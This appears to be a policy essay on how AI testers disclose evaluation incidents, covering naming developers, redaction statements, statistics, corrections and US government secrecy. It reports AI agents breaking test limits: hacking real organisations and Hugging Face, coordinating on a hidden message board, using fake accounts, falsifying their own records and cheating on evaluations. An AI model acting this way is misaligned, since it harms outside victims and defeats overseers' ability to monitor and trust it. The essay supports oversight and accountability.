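Testers may be most willing to name developers whose cooperation they don't need, and CAISI's record fits this. It needed nothing from DeepSeek, which publishes its model files, and it titled its 2025 announcement *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That same month, NIST titled its description of the work that uncovered the ChatGPT Agent flaws *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. CyberScoop's coverage of that work relied largely on the two companies'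 own accounts of what they had shared with American and British testers.

Dependence on developers does not explain AISI's record as a whole. AISI named Anthropic and OpenAI in August although it wanted to test their next models, and it published its finding about Astra within a month of OpenAI letting it test the model. Dependence does not explain GAO's decision either, since GAO withheld the individual results even though it needed no company's permission. It may explain some of AISI's caution in May 2024, when AISI was still trying to secure early access, but AISI had apparently become more confident within six months.

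There are other explanations for CAISI's choices. Anyone can download an open-weight model and check a report about it, and publishing the report doesn't reveal anything shared in confidence. The centre's work on Chinese models also serves a national purpose. In a letter, Senator Budd praised CAISI for helping researchers and businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). A tester with that aim has a reason to name foreign developers even if it is not afraid of offending American ones.

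The public record cannot show whether CAISI favours American developers, because it contains only what testers published. Outsiders do not know how many of CAISI's evaluations found a serious problem in an American model. The strongest evidence against favouritism would be a critical report, published in CAISI's own name, on a flaw that an American partner had not yet fixed. The 2024 jailbreak finding comes close, but CAISI's predecessor published it under a different administration.

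Whatever the motive, this can mislead buyers much as the stapler database did. A company that reads detailed criticism of DeepSeek and brief, friendly notices about American developers may conclude that the American models have fewer flaws. That may well be true, and CAISI's jailbreak figures support it for the models it compared in 2025. But a buyer cannot tell how much of the difference in the number of critical reports comes from the models and how much from the tester's choice of what to publish.

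A tester can reduce this doubt by adopting a written rule on naming developers before it has any findings, and by applying the same rule to foreign and domestic developers. It can also publish each year how many incidents it has not made public and how many of those involve developers that grant it voluntary access. If several developers grant such access, the figure would not identify any of them, but legislators could see whether the tester was giving them more privacy than other developers.

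### What AISI's figures say about the two named models

Once a tester names more than one developer, readers will compare them. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 acted outside the limits in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, or 3 per cent. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this improbable if the two models were equally likely to misbehave and the runs were independent. It takes the ten runs with incidents as given and works out how chance would divide them among the 78 runs. The probability that exactly k of the ten belong to Mythos 5 is

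P(k) = C(43, k) × C(35, 10 − k) / C(78, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives about 0.016 for nine and 0.002 for ten. Adding the results in the other direction that are no more likely than the one AISI saw (none or one of the ten belonging to Mythos 5) brings the total to about 0.02. Researchers often treat anything below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, so a journalist could easily present the figure as proof that Anthropic's model is the more dangerous.

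But the runs were not independent, because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them. AISI's post does not give the number of runs this affected. If two of the nine Mythos 5 runs with incidents would have had none without those accounts, leaving them out makes the comparison 7 of 41 against 1 of 35 and raises the probability to about 0.06. Leaving out four such runs gives 5 of 39 against 1 of 35, and a probability of about 0.20. The one GPT-5.6 Sol run with an incident was not independent either, because of the login token it had picked up.

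AISI's post does not say how often each model received the faulty prompt, so the two may also have faced different conditions. Suppose two identical models would misbehave in 30 per cent of runs with the faulty prompt and 3 per cent with the correct one. If one received the faulty prompt in 25 of 43 runs and the other in 5 of 35, their expected rates of misbehaviour would be 19 and 7 per cent. Much of the apparent gap between the models would then come from how AISI's staff distributed the prompts.

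Persistence may also affect how many incidents a model causes. An agent that keeps trying for a day has more chances to break a rule than one that gives up after an hour, so a more capable model can look less trustworthy because it got further. A developer's customers would still want to know about the incidents, but they would also need to know why the model had more of them.

Naming two models from AISI's October experiment also made the others look better than the evidence justified. The five models that AISI's post did not name had 44 runs between them and no recorded incidents. That is about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in one run out of ten has a 39 per cent chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

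Experts who commented in August doubted that the problem lay with one company. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, said that similar behaviour in several developers' models suggested a more stubborn problem than a quirk of one company's training. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute put more of the responsibility on the people who set up such tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. If she is right, a report that names only the model's developer leaves out the tester's share of the responsibility. That is one more reason for testers to name themselves and disclose their own errors in the same report.

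Neither developer publicly objected to being named. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. OpenAI told Scientific American that AISI's conditions did "not reflect ordinary use". Both developers drew attention to the test, which was fair because AISI had said much the same.

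A tester that wants to rank models needs an experiment designed for that. The tester should give every model the same prompts, wipe any accounts and messages between runs, keep agents from meeting one another online, and decide what to compare before looking at the results. It also needs many more runs. To reliably distinguish a model that misbehaves 10 per cent of the time from one that misbehaves 5 per cent of the time, it would need more than 400 runs of each. Until then, it can name the developers, give the number of runs, and state that the figures are not a ranking of their models.

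### When to name, when to wait and when to leave the name out

The main argument for naming a developer straight away is that readers can act on the name. A hospital that uses the model can check its own logs, and a software project can look for suspicious contributions. Naming also clears uninvolved developers. Journalists can often work out the developer's identity from public traces, so a report that omits the name may only delay the news and make the tester look evasive.

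Critics reply that people can go on believing an early accusation after investigators have withdrawn it. The FDA's disclaimer partly addresses this by stating exactly what the agency has and has not concluded, but many people will see only the headline. The tester can do more by choosing a claim that it will not have to withdraw. It could write "our agent, running this model, attacked this system" rather than "this model is unsafe," which may be false if the cause turns out to be a faulty prompt. If the tester later clears the model, it should say so at the top of the original report, where people who look up the incident will find it.

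Another objection is that naming developers punishes companies that volunteer for tests, while those that refuse stay out of the news. Anthropic and OpenAI appeared in AISI's August report partly because they had supplied their models without filters. This is unfair, though the evidence so far does not show that it drives developers away from testing. Publishing a list of the companies that refuse would make it less unfair.

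The developer should be named immediately when the tester is sure which model was involved, people outside the test could use the name to protect themselves or to check what happened, and the name would not itself help an attacker. Incidents that reach people outside the test nearly always meet all three conditions. Most safeguard weaknesses also meet them, because attackers learn little from hearing that a tester found a jailbreak.

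Delayed naming is appropriate when the tester cannot yet interpret a finding, or when naming the developer would direct malicious users to a particular product, such as a model that gives far more help with a biological weapon than its rivals do. The tester can announce that such a model exists and name the developer once safeguards are in place. A developer might also argue that it should have time to find out whether its model or the test was at fault.

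If the tester promises to name the developer only when the developer has finished its repairs or the parties agree on the cause, it may never do so, as the FDA's refusal letters illustrate. The delay therefore needs a fixed end. A reasonable limit is the same 90 days after which the tester should publish its fuller report on a capability or a weakness. The tester should name the developer sooner if somebody else identifies it first or if speculation begins to harm the developer's rivals.

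Permanent anonymity is justified when the developer's name would add nothing. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted to cheat. The lesson is that evaluators should check for cheating, whichever developer they work with. A name would also add nothing to a report of a fault in a cyber range, or of odd behaviour in a sealed test that the tester has seen only once or twice. Supporters' argument for wider anonymity, that developers would share more if reports left out their names, justifies protecting information that developers volunteer but not what testers observe themselves.

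Even then, anonymity works only if readers cannot identify the model from the details and no customer would choose differently on learning its name. In AISI's colour-coded results of 2024, the names would not have changed a customer's choice based on jailbreaks, where all five models did badly, but they could have changed one based on the agent tasks, where two models did better than the rest. AISI could have named the five models as a group, as GAO later did with its four chatbots, and still identified the individual scores only by colour.

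Naming a group is fair only when the finding applies to every member. If one chatbot in GAO's test had produced an attack plan and three had refused, a report that named all four without giving each one's result would have damaged three companies for the failure of one. The FDA's listing did similar damage to the 12 statin products that needed no new warning. In such a case, the tester should name the chatbot that failed. If the name would help attackers, the tester should hold back the whole list until it can name that chatbot.

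## Deciding what the report says and leaves out

Besides the developer's name, a tester might publish details such as the prompt that defeated a filter, the transcript of an attack, the owner of a website that an agent broke into, and the staff mistake that let the agent out. In July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which belongs to an international network of government testers, published advice for AI evaluators of all kinds on what to include and what to hold back. The advice is in *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, the Canadian government's industry department.

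### The Canadian guidance and its gaps

ISED wants evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, they should give the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. They should disclose more when the system could do more harm.

The guidance identifies three kinds of material to withhold:

- **Hazardous data**, such as questions that contain details of how to make a weapon. The evaluator can instead explain how it wrote and checked the questions, and make up harmless examples.
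- **Adversarial techniques**, such as a working jailbreak.
- **Test sets that could leak into training.** Evaluators can publish some questions and keep the rest, then compare a model's scores on the two sets to see whether it has trained on the published ones.

Details withheld from the public can still be shared with others. Under tiered disclosure, the public gets enough to understand the finding, trusted bodies such as governments and other institutes get more sensitive material, and the developer gets the full details it needs to fix the problem.

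Trusted bodies do not all need the same information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the British and American institutes share some categories of information with the international network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. For example, a warning about a faulty cyber range could go to every member, while a working attack on an unreleased model could go only to the institutes testing that model.

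ISED wrote the guidance for evaluations that go as planned, so it gives no advice on naming victims or admitting the tester's own errors. It also covers only conflicts of interest that come from the tester's relationship with the developer, but after an incident the tester may also want to protect itself.

The rule on adversarial techniques is also hard to apply to a real attack. ISED asks evaluators to withhold from the public any feature of a test that could assist malicious actors, but almost any account of an attack could assist one slightly. On a literal reading, AISI should not have revealed in August that an agent used a second fake account to vouch for the first. But software maintainers needed that information, and the tactic was already familiar to human fraudsters.

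### A test for each detail

A tester can ask whether each detail helps readers judge the risk or protect themselves, and whether it gives an attacker more help than public information already does.

The report should include details that help readers and give attackers nothing new, and leave out details that help only attackers. If a detail would help both, the tester can publish a general version and give the full version to whoever can fix the problem. Details that help nobody can go in an appendix or be left out.

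Comparing details with what is already public prevents pointless secrecy. If a jailbreak has circulated on forums for months, omitting it from the report doesn't hinder attackers, but it keeps companies that never visit those forums from learning about it. Confirmation that the jailbreak still works on a particular model may be new, though, so the tester should count that as a separate detail.

Details that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. To check for this, the tester can ask a colleague who did not work on the case to recreate the weakness from the draft with help from a capable AI model, and ask a second colleague to try using only public sources. If the draft cuts the work from ten hours to nine, it is probably safe to publish, but if it cuts the work to one hour, it needs editing. The colleague with the draft should have an AI model because attackers will have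 one. METR (2026) reported that the hackers who targeted it in May relied heavily on AI agents to look for flaws in its systems.

The table applies the test to two invented cases. In the first, testers bypass a chatbot's filter on dangerous chemistry in 60 of 200 attempts, and the developer has not yet fixed the weakness. In the second, staff misconfigure a firewall, and in one of 60 runs an agent reaches the internet and alters a charity's website.

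| Detail | Safeguard weakness | Agent incident |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Publish, so that customers can tell whether they use it | Publish, for the same reason |
| Settings | Publish whether the usual filters were on, but withhold any setting that makes the attack easier | Publish, including which filters were off and that internet access was an accident |
| Number of runs | Publish 60 of 200, with the margin of uncertainty | Publish 1 of 60, and how many of the logs staff have checked |
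| Method | Publish how long the attack took to develop and how much skill it needed, and give the prompts only to the developer | Publish what the agent did, in order, without its commands or the flaw it used |
| Transcripts | Withhold, apart from harmless extracts | Publish edited extracts, and give the charity everything that concerns its site |
| Victims' names | None to publish | Let the charity decide |
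| The tester's mistakes | Publish any that affected the count, such as a scoring error | Publish the firewall error, without the name of the person who made it |

#### Numbers

A percentage reported alone can mislead. ISED recommends giving almost every result a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true rates that would fit what the tester saw. For the chatbot, the 95 per cent interval is about 24 to 37 per cent, so readers can be fairly sure that the filter fails often. The agent misbehaved in 1.7 per cent of runs, but the interval is about 0.3 to 9 per cent, so the true rate could be one run in 300 or one in 11. Even that interval assumes that the runs were independent.

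When a report covers several models, its opening paragraph should give the number of unsanctioned actions each model took. *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (Cimpanu, 2026) said that two models in AISI's test had tried to hack real organisations. That made the two sound equally involved, although Mythos 5 had taken nearly all of the unsanctioned actions.

#### Transcripts and names

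Transcripts are the hardest item to edit, because a single page can contain an attack method, a stranger's email address and a developer's trade secret. They often include the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do, which readers need in order to judge why it acted as it did.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face break-in, quotes 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, so that readers can tell its words from the model's, and put angle brackets around any part it was unsure it had understood. It was so unsure of one extract that it published no paraphrase, to avoid giving a false sense of precision.

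Removing a person's name may not keep them anonymous if the extracts contain a searchable phrase. In AISI's case, reporters found both the student and the project. Before publishing, a tester should tell the people involved that journalists may identify them, and ask whether they want a contact at the institute for press enquiries.

### Redaction statements

Readers also need a redaction statement covering who removed material, what kind of material it was, and whether it mattered to the conclusions.

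METR has disclosed redactions in several ways. After it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato wrote in a forum comment that the redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of them had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states once, at the top, that none of the four companies it covers removed anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

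METR gave nearly the same assurance about OpenAI in its August report on Hugging Face. The exceptions included some figures on the agents' budgets, some context on how OpenAI had trained the main model, and part of METR's method for estimating how much of the record was missing. They were scattered through 91 pages, and a list of them at the front would have helped.

The terms of the engagement made the assurance valuable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the engagement's general scope and terms. But METR had to disclose in its opening statement whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two could not agree how to describe, so OpenAI could not suppress such a finding and still make the report look complete.

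In November METR published a much less reassuring statement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details might help rival developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

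On the same day, METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR told readers of the review that the text described every redaction important to its conclusions, and gave no warning that most of the best evidence was missing. Without the two statements, readers would have had no reason to treat the two documents differently.

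#### How much can readers take on trust?

Anthropic had defended this kind of arrangement three weeks earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), arguing that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

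Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, is wary of relying on evaluators' conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Auditors, by contrast, can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to keep them. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment.

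Cotra's objection matters more for claims about why an incident happened than for claims about what happened. If a public body reports that an agent altered a website, readers can reasonably trust it, because the logs show whether it happened and the website's owner can confirm it. Without seeing the evidence, they have much less reason to accept the body's explanation of why the agent did it. If a developer wants to redact part of a report, the tester should therefore resist most strongly when the redaction would remove evidence about causes.

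A government tester should also be in a stronger position than METR, provided that its agreement lets it decide which changes to accept. Its statement can then separate what the developer asked for from what the tester removed itself, since the developer's reasons are usually commercial and the tester's usually concern security or privacy. For the invented agent incident, it might read:

The developer asked the institute to remove five passages. The institute removed two that described how the developer trained the model and kept the other three. It also removed the agent's commands, for security, and the charity's name, at the charity's request. Readers can still check what happened, but the missing training details are important to the institute's view of the cause.

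Redaction statements do not cover changes of tone. METR changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of its August report after feedback from OpenAI. In a footnote, it admitted that its awareness of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again had influenced its judgment while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stood by its substantive conclusions. Few evaluators are so frank, but readers still cannot tell which sentences METR softened. A government tester could solve this by publishing the developer's written comments with the report, much as the NTSB puts companies' proposed findings in its public docket.

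### How METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its understanding of what the agents did on its network and on Hugging Face's (OpenAI, 2026). It asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. On 29 July they agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, what the agents did and why, whether the agents hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. Two people from METR and one from Redwood then worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total.

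| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Nothing with confidence, because they had little time and did not know how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The agents' reasoning in outline, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | How large groups of agents had organised their work, and that some had falsified parts of their own records |

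The investigators found out how much was missing from the transcripts by comparing them with an independent record, OpenAI's copy of an improvised message board that the agents had used. During the second visit, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts. Using these, the investigators traced 93 messages out of a new sample of 100 to the exact action that had sent them, and six more to a likely author.

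A government tester can do something similar by comparing its agents' transcripts with its network logs. If the logs contain connections that do not appear in any transcript, the tester has not yet seen the whole incident and should not publish a total.

The larger set changed the findings considerably. METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

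#### The limits METR stated

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Those dates excluded the unsanctioned message boards its agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. The Decoder lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs: the ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour, complete transcripts or test environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. In August METR had interviews and, by the end, most of the transcripts, so it could describe how the agents behaved but not how their training had led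 to that behaviour.

The most awkward limitation was that the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did this because nobody could read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. The agents made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. METR found no case of them lying, but was not confident it would have noticed. A model from another developer would have avoided that doubt, though OpenAI might not have let a rival's model read its transcripts.

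METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It disclosed all these limits itself. It also had not seen OpenAI's own report before the two organisations published on the same day. Fortune (2026) pointed out what OpenAI had left out of its 37-page report, a comparison that would have been harder with one joint report.

### When the tester's own set-up failed

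AISI admitted several faults of its own in August, but it had decided which faults to look for. Any tester in that position has a conflict of interest, even if its staff are honest. They may examine the model's conduct in detail but not question their own risk assessment.

The first precaution, an internal one, is to have the people who designed or approved the test supply and check facts but leave the writing to someone else, as the parties to an NTSB investigation do. If an incident reached outsiders, the tester also needs an independent review, and the reviewer should meet the same standards as evaluators of companies. Anthropic believes that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess. METR says on its website that it will reduce its conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

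Reviewers without ties are hard to find. AISI wanted METR to review the July incident, and Anthropic planned to have METR review both that incident and Anthropic's own. But METR counts AISI among its partners and has worked with both of the developers whose models were involved. These ties do not disqualify METR, since few other organisations can interpret such transcripts, but METR should list them in its review.

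Another solution is to divide the work. A specialist such as METR could examine the agents' behaviour, while a public audit office examined the institute's decisions: who approved internet access, what they knew about the risk, and whether anyone objected. The auditors could work from records such as meeting minutes, so they wouldn't need to understand a chain of thought. GAO's covert test of four chatbots suggests that audit offices can also acquire some technical skill.

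The reviewer should be free to look beyond the dates and questions the tester first proposes. A reviewer limited to the week of an attack, for instance, could not find out whether staff had ignored a similar warning a month earlier. The reviewer should also publish its own report, and the tester should be entitled to check facts and ask for security redactions.

### METR's account of its own security failures

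METR faced a smaller version of this problem when hackers attacked it twice in 2026. It investigated with its outside security consultants, then published an account in August.

In March, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to a developer's public models, and over three weeks they used credits worth about $600,000. METR explained that a researcher had kept the key on a personal cloud machine that was running an app whose login check had silently stopped working. It said nobody noticed sooner because its evaluations normally use so much computing that the heavy traffic looked ordinary, and because the developer had supplied the credits for free, so there was no bill and no spending limit. These details let other testers that receive free credits check whether they would miss a similar theft. METR left out the researcher's name, which they don't need for that check.

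In May, while hackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished evaluation results. Some of the results came from sensitive models and should not have been in the database. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the flaw.

The account has weaknesses too. METR called both incidents near misses, which fits the May exposure, but in March the thieves succeeded. It also put in a footnote the embarrassing fact that it had restored the exposed service a few days after taking it offline, with the flaw still there. METR disclosed that several AI companies saw the text before publication and that it made minor wording changes in response, but it did not describe the changes.

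### Corrections

A tester that publishes quickly will sometimes be wrong, as Anthropic was when it first counted its incidents. METR (2026) set a good example in May, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and readers could compare the two reviews to check whether this criticism had become milder.

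A corrected incident report should have a dated note at the top that states the old claim, the new one, and whether the conclusions have changed. The tester should keep the earlier version online unless it contains something dangerous or private. The tester should also contact anyone who acted on the mistake. If the tester first reported that an agent had only read a charity's files, but later finds from the logs that the agent had changed some, the tester should telephone the charity before publishing the correction.

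Testers cannot take back a published attack method once people have copied it. If staff are unsure whether a detail is dangerous, they should therefore leave it out, since they can add it later. They can publish a harmless fact they are unsure of if readers need it soon and the report states the uncertainty.

### Signs of a poor report

Legislators, journalists and customers can often recognise a weak incident report without any technical knowledge. They should be suspicious if:

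- The report gives a percentage without the number of runs, or a number of incidents without saying how many logs staff searched.
- It states that there is "no evidence" of harm but does not explain who looked, where, or whether they contacted the people affected.
- Its account of the model's behaviour is vivid, but its account of the tester's conduct consists of a phrase such as "a configuration issue".
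- It has no redaction statement, or has one that does not distinguish the developer's requests from the tester's own decisions.
- It cites security as the reason for leaving out something that would embarrass the developer or the tester but would be useless to an attacker.
- The dates of discovery, warning and publication are incomplete.
- The reviewer is "independent", but the report does not reveal who chose the reviewer, who paid, or what the reviewer could not see.
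- A reader who thinks an agent may have contacted them has no way of finding out.

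## When the government forbids publication

A government can stop its own tester from publishing anything, as the Trump administration apparently did to CAISI in June 2026, which leaves the public without even a heavily redacted report to judge. The tester needs to know what the ban covers and whom it may still tell. Everyone else needs some way to check that officials imposed the ban to protect security rather than to shield a company or themselves.

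### How CAISI stopped publishing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

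The order is unclear about the NSA director's power. It directs the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", then gives "such a determination" to the director. Senator Budd's office took this to mean that the director decides when to share assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean that the director decides which models cross the threshold. On either reading, the order classifies only the measurement of hacking ability and does not forbid a tester to report that an agent attacked somebody.

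The instruction to stop publishing reportedly came separately, a week later. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. CAISI could still evaluate models and work with other agencies.

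During the pause, CAISI still reported on the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI in July, and it has continued to issue general guidance. But Congress began asking in August why the reports on models had stopped, according to ABC News, and CAISI was still not publishing its research in November. By then the pause had lasted five months, three of them after the agencies' 60 days had run out.

The administration finished the framework on time, by 1 August, but did not publish it. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). Even the companies that officials briefed were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Its sources also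 said that the framework had no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents that models cause before release. Publishing the framework would therefore not be enough to get such incidents disclosed.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four federal bodies on 7 August for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participants. Agencies normally have 20 working days to answer a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Cairncross's office replied that it would need longer because of limited resources, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

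The group sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that it wants only the rules for taking part, not classified information such as the benchmarks or the threshold. It contrasts the government's silence with the detailed reports that OpenAI and METR published within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in.

The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages disclosed almost nothing except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the conversation. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but the government refused that as well on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld records.

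| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal advice |
| A draft executive order, with discussion of the government's legal authority | 7 | Internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

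The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not safely release any part of the 60 pages. No court appears to have ruled on these claims by early December, and the framework remains secret.

The claim about the partners' names is plausible, because the government says it drew them from customer lists that companies had supplied in confidence. The national security claim for the framework is harder to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have added classified material to the final text, or classified the text later. President Obama's 2009 classification rules allow an agency to classify a record after somebody requests it, but only if a senior official personally takes part in the decision. They also forbid classifying anything to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment.

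The agency has to prove that an exemption applies. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, explained that judges can accept an agency's sworn account if it is reasonably specific and nothing in the record contradicts it. Protect Democracy can point to the August remark as a contradiction. But judges usually defer to the government on national security, so Protect Democracy could still lose.

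### The case for secrecy

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. CAISI's reports were reportedly paused because officials feared that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Senator Budd wanted CAISI to publish but accepted that adversaries might steal American technology.

Published capability results can help an adversary decide which model to steal. Stealing a model's weights is difficult and risky, so a foreign intelligence agency needs to know which model is worth the effort. If CAISI reported that only one unreleased model could break into a power company's control system, the agency would know which one to target. A detailed report could also help attackers plan. Suppose beginners using a model complete the first four steps of making a dangerous pathogen and fail at the fifth. A terrorist group that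 read this would know that it could use the model for the first four steps and needed an expert only for the fifth.

A government that wants to hide one model's test results may also have to withhold the results for every other model, including the safe ones. If CAISI tested ten models and published nine reassuring reports, everyone would infer that the tenth had done badly. That may help customers, but thieves would also know which model to steal.

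That argument justifies treating all ten models alike, but CAISI could also do that by publishing the same short notice for each, with the test date and subjects covered. It could still report incidents, because an agent that attacks a stranger's website has not necessarily shown any ability that a thief would want. The argument is also weaker once a model is on sale, because anyone can then measure much of what it can do. AISI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks in September, so American silence would have hidden little about that behaviour.

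In his letter of 26 June, Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise and asked only that the administration let CAISI work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help outside researchers and companies understand advanced models. The letter shows that someone can accept the security argument and still oppose a general ban.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the agencies that now hold the findings, though it does not discuss the pause. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government's work on AI risks. These agencies may still do good work, but if they misread a test, outside experts cannot correct them without seeing the result. The Federation of American Scientists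 raises a similar concern about the NSA director, who both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

The Associated Press story on ABC News also raises a concern about CAISI's independence. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more influence and money. The story gives no evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but the public would be unlikely to notice if someone did, because there are no published reports to compare with the developers' own accounts.

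### Which incidents the security argument covers

The security argument for forbidding publication is strongest when an incident involves dangerous capabilities. Even then, a government could usually publish a general description without naming the model. If only one company has a model with that capability, a general description could still identify the model, and a short delay in publication would be reasonable.

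Security rarely justifies withholding more about a safeguard weakness than the method of exploiting it. The main exception is a weakness that an attacker could easily rediscover from a one-sentence description.

A model's unexpected behaviour in a sealed test seldom needs to be kept secret from an adversary. A foreign government gains little from learning that an agent copied an answer file, for example. The design of a classified test may need protection, but the tester can describe the fault in general terms without revealing the questions.

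The argument for secrecy is weakest when the test affects outsiders. The victims may already have evidence of the attack, as the student in Texas did in July, so secrecy would mainly keep other people from learning about it. The tester may have to withhold details of a software flaw the agent used, but not the fact that a government test harmed somebody.

A ban on publication should never stop the tester from warning victims. Intelligence agencies already split reports at a "tear line", with the secret part above it and a version that people without a security clearance can read below it. A tester could use the same format to tell a hospital, "Disconnect this server and cancel these three passwords," without explaining which model broke in or how. If officials classify even those instructions, the hospital remains exposed and the secrecy protects only the attacker or the tester.

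### How governments decide which software flaws to keep secret

The American and British governments already have procedures for a similar choice. When their intelligence agencies find a software flaw that nobody else knows about, they can tell the vendor, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on people. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. ("Equities" are the interests each agency wants to protect.) GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, described its own Equities Process a year later.

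| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board from ten departments and agencies, including Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and the CIA. The NSA runs the secretariat. | Experts from the intelligence agencies, then a GCHQ board that can include other departments. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre chairs an oversight committee. |
| What they weigh | Risk to users, value for intelligence and policing, harm to companies, and relations with other countries | Whether anyone can fix the flaw, its intelligence value, and the harm if somebody else exploits it |
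| When they review a decision to keep a flaw | Every year | At least every year |
| What the public learns | The total number of flaws disclosed, when the government releases it | How the process works, and some comment from the judge who oversees the agencies |

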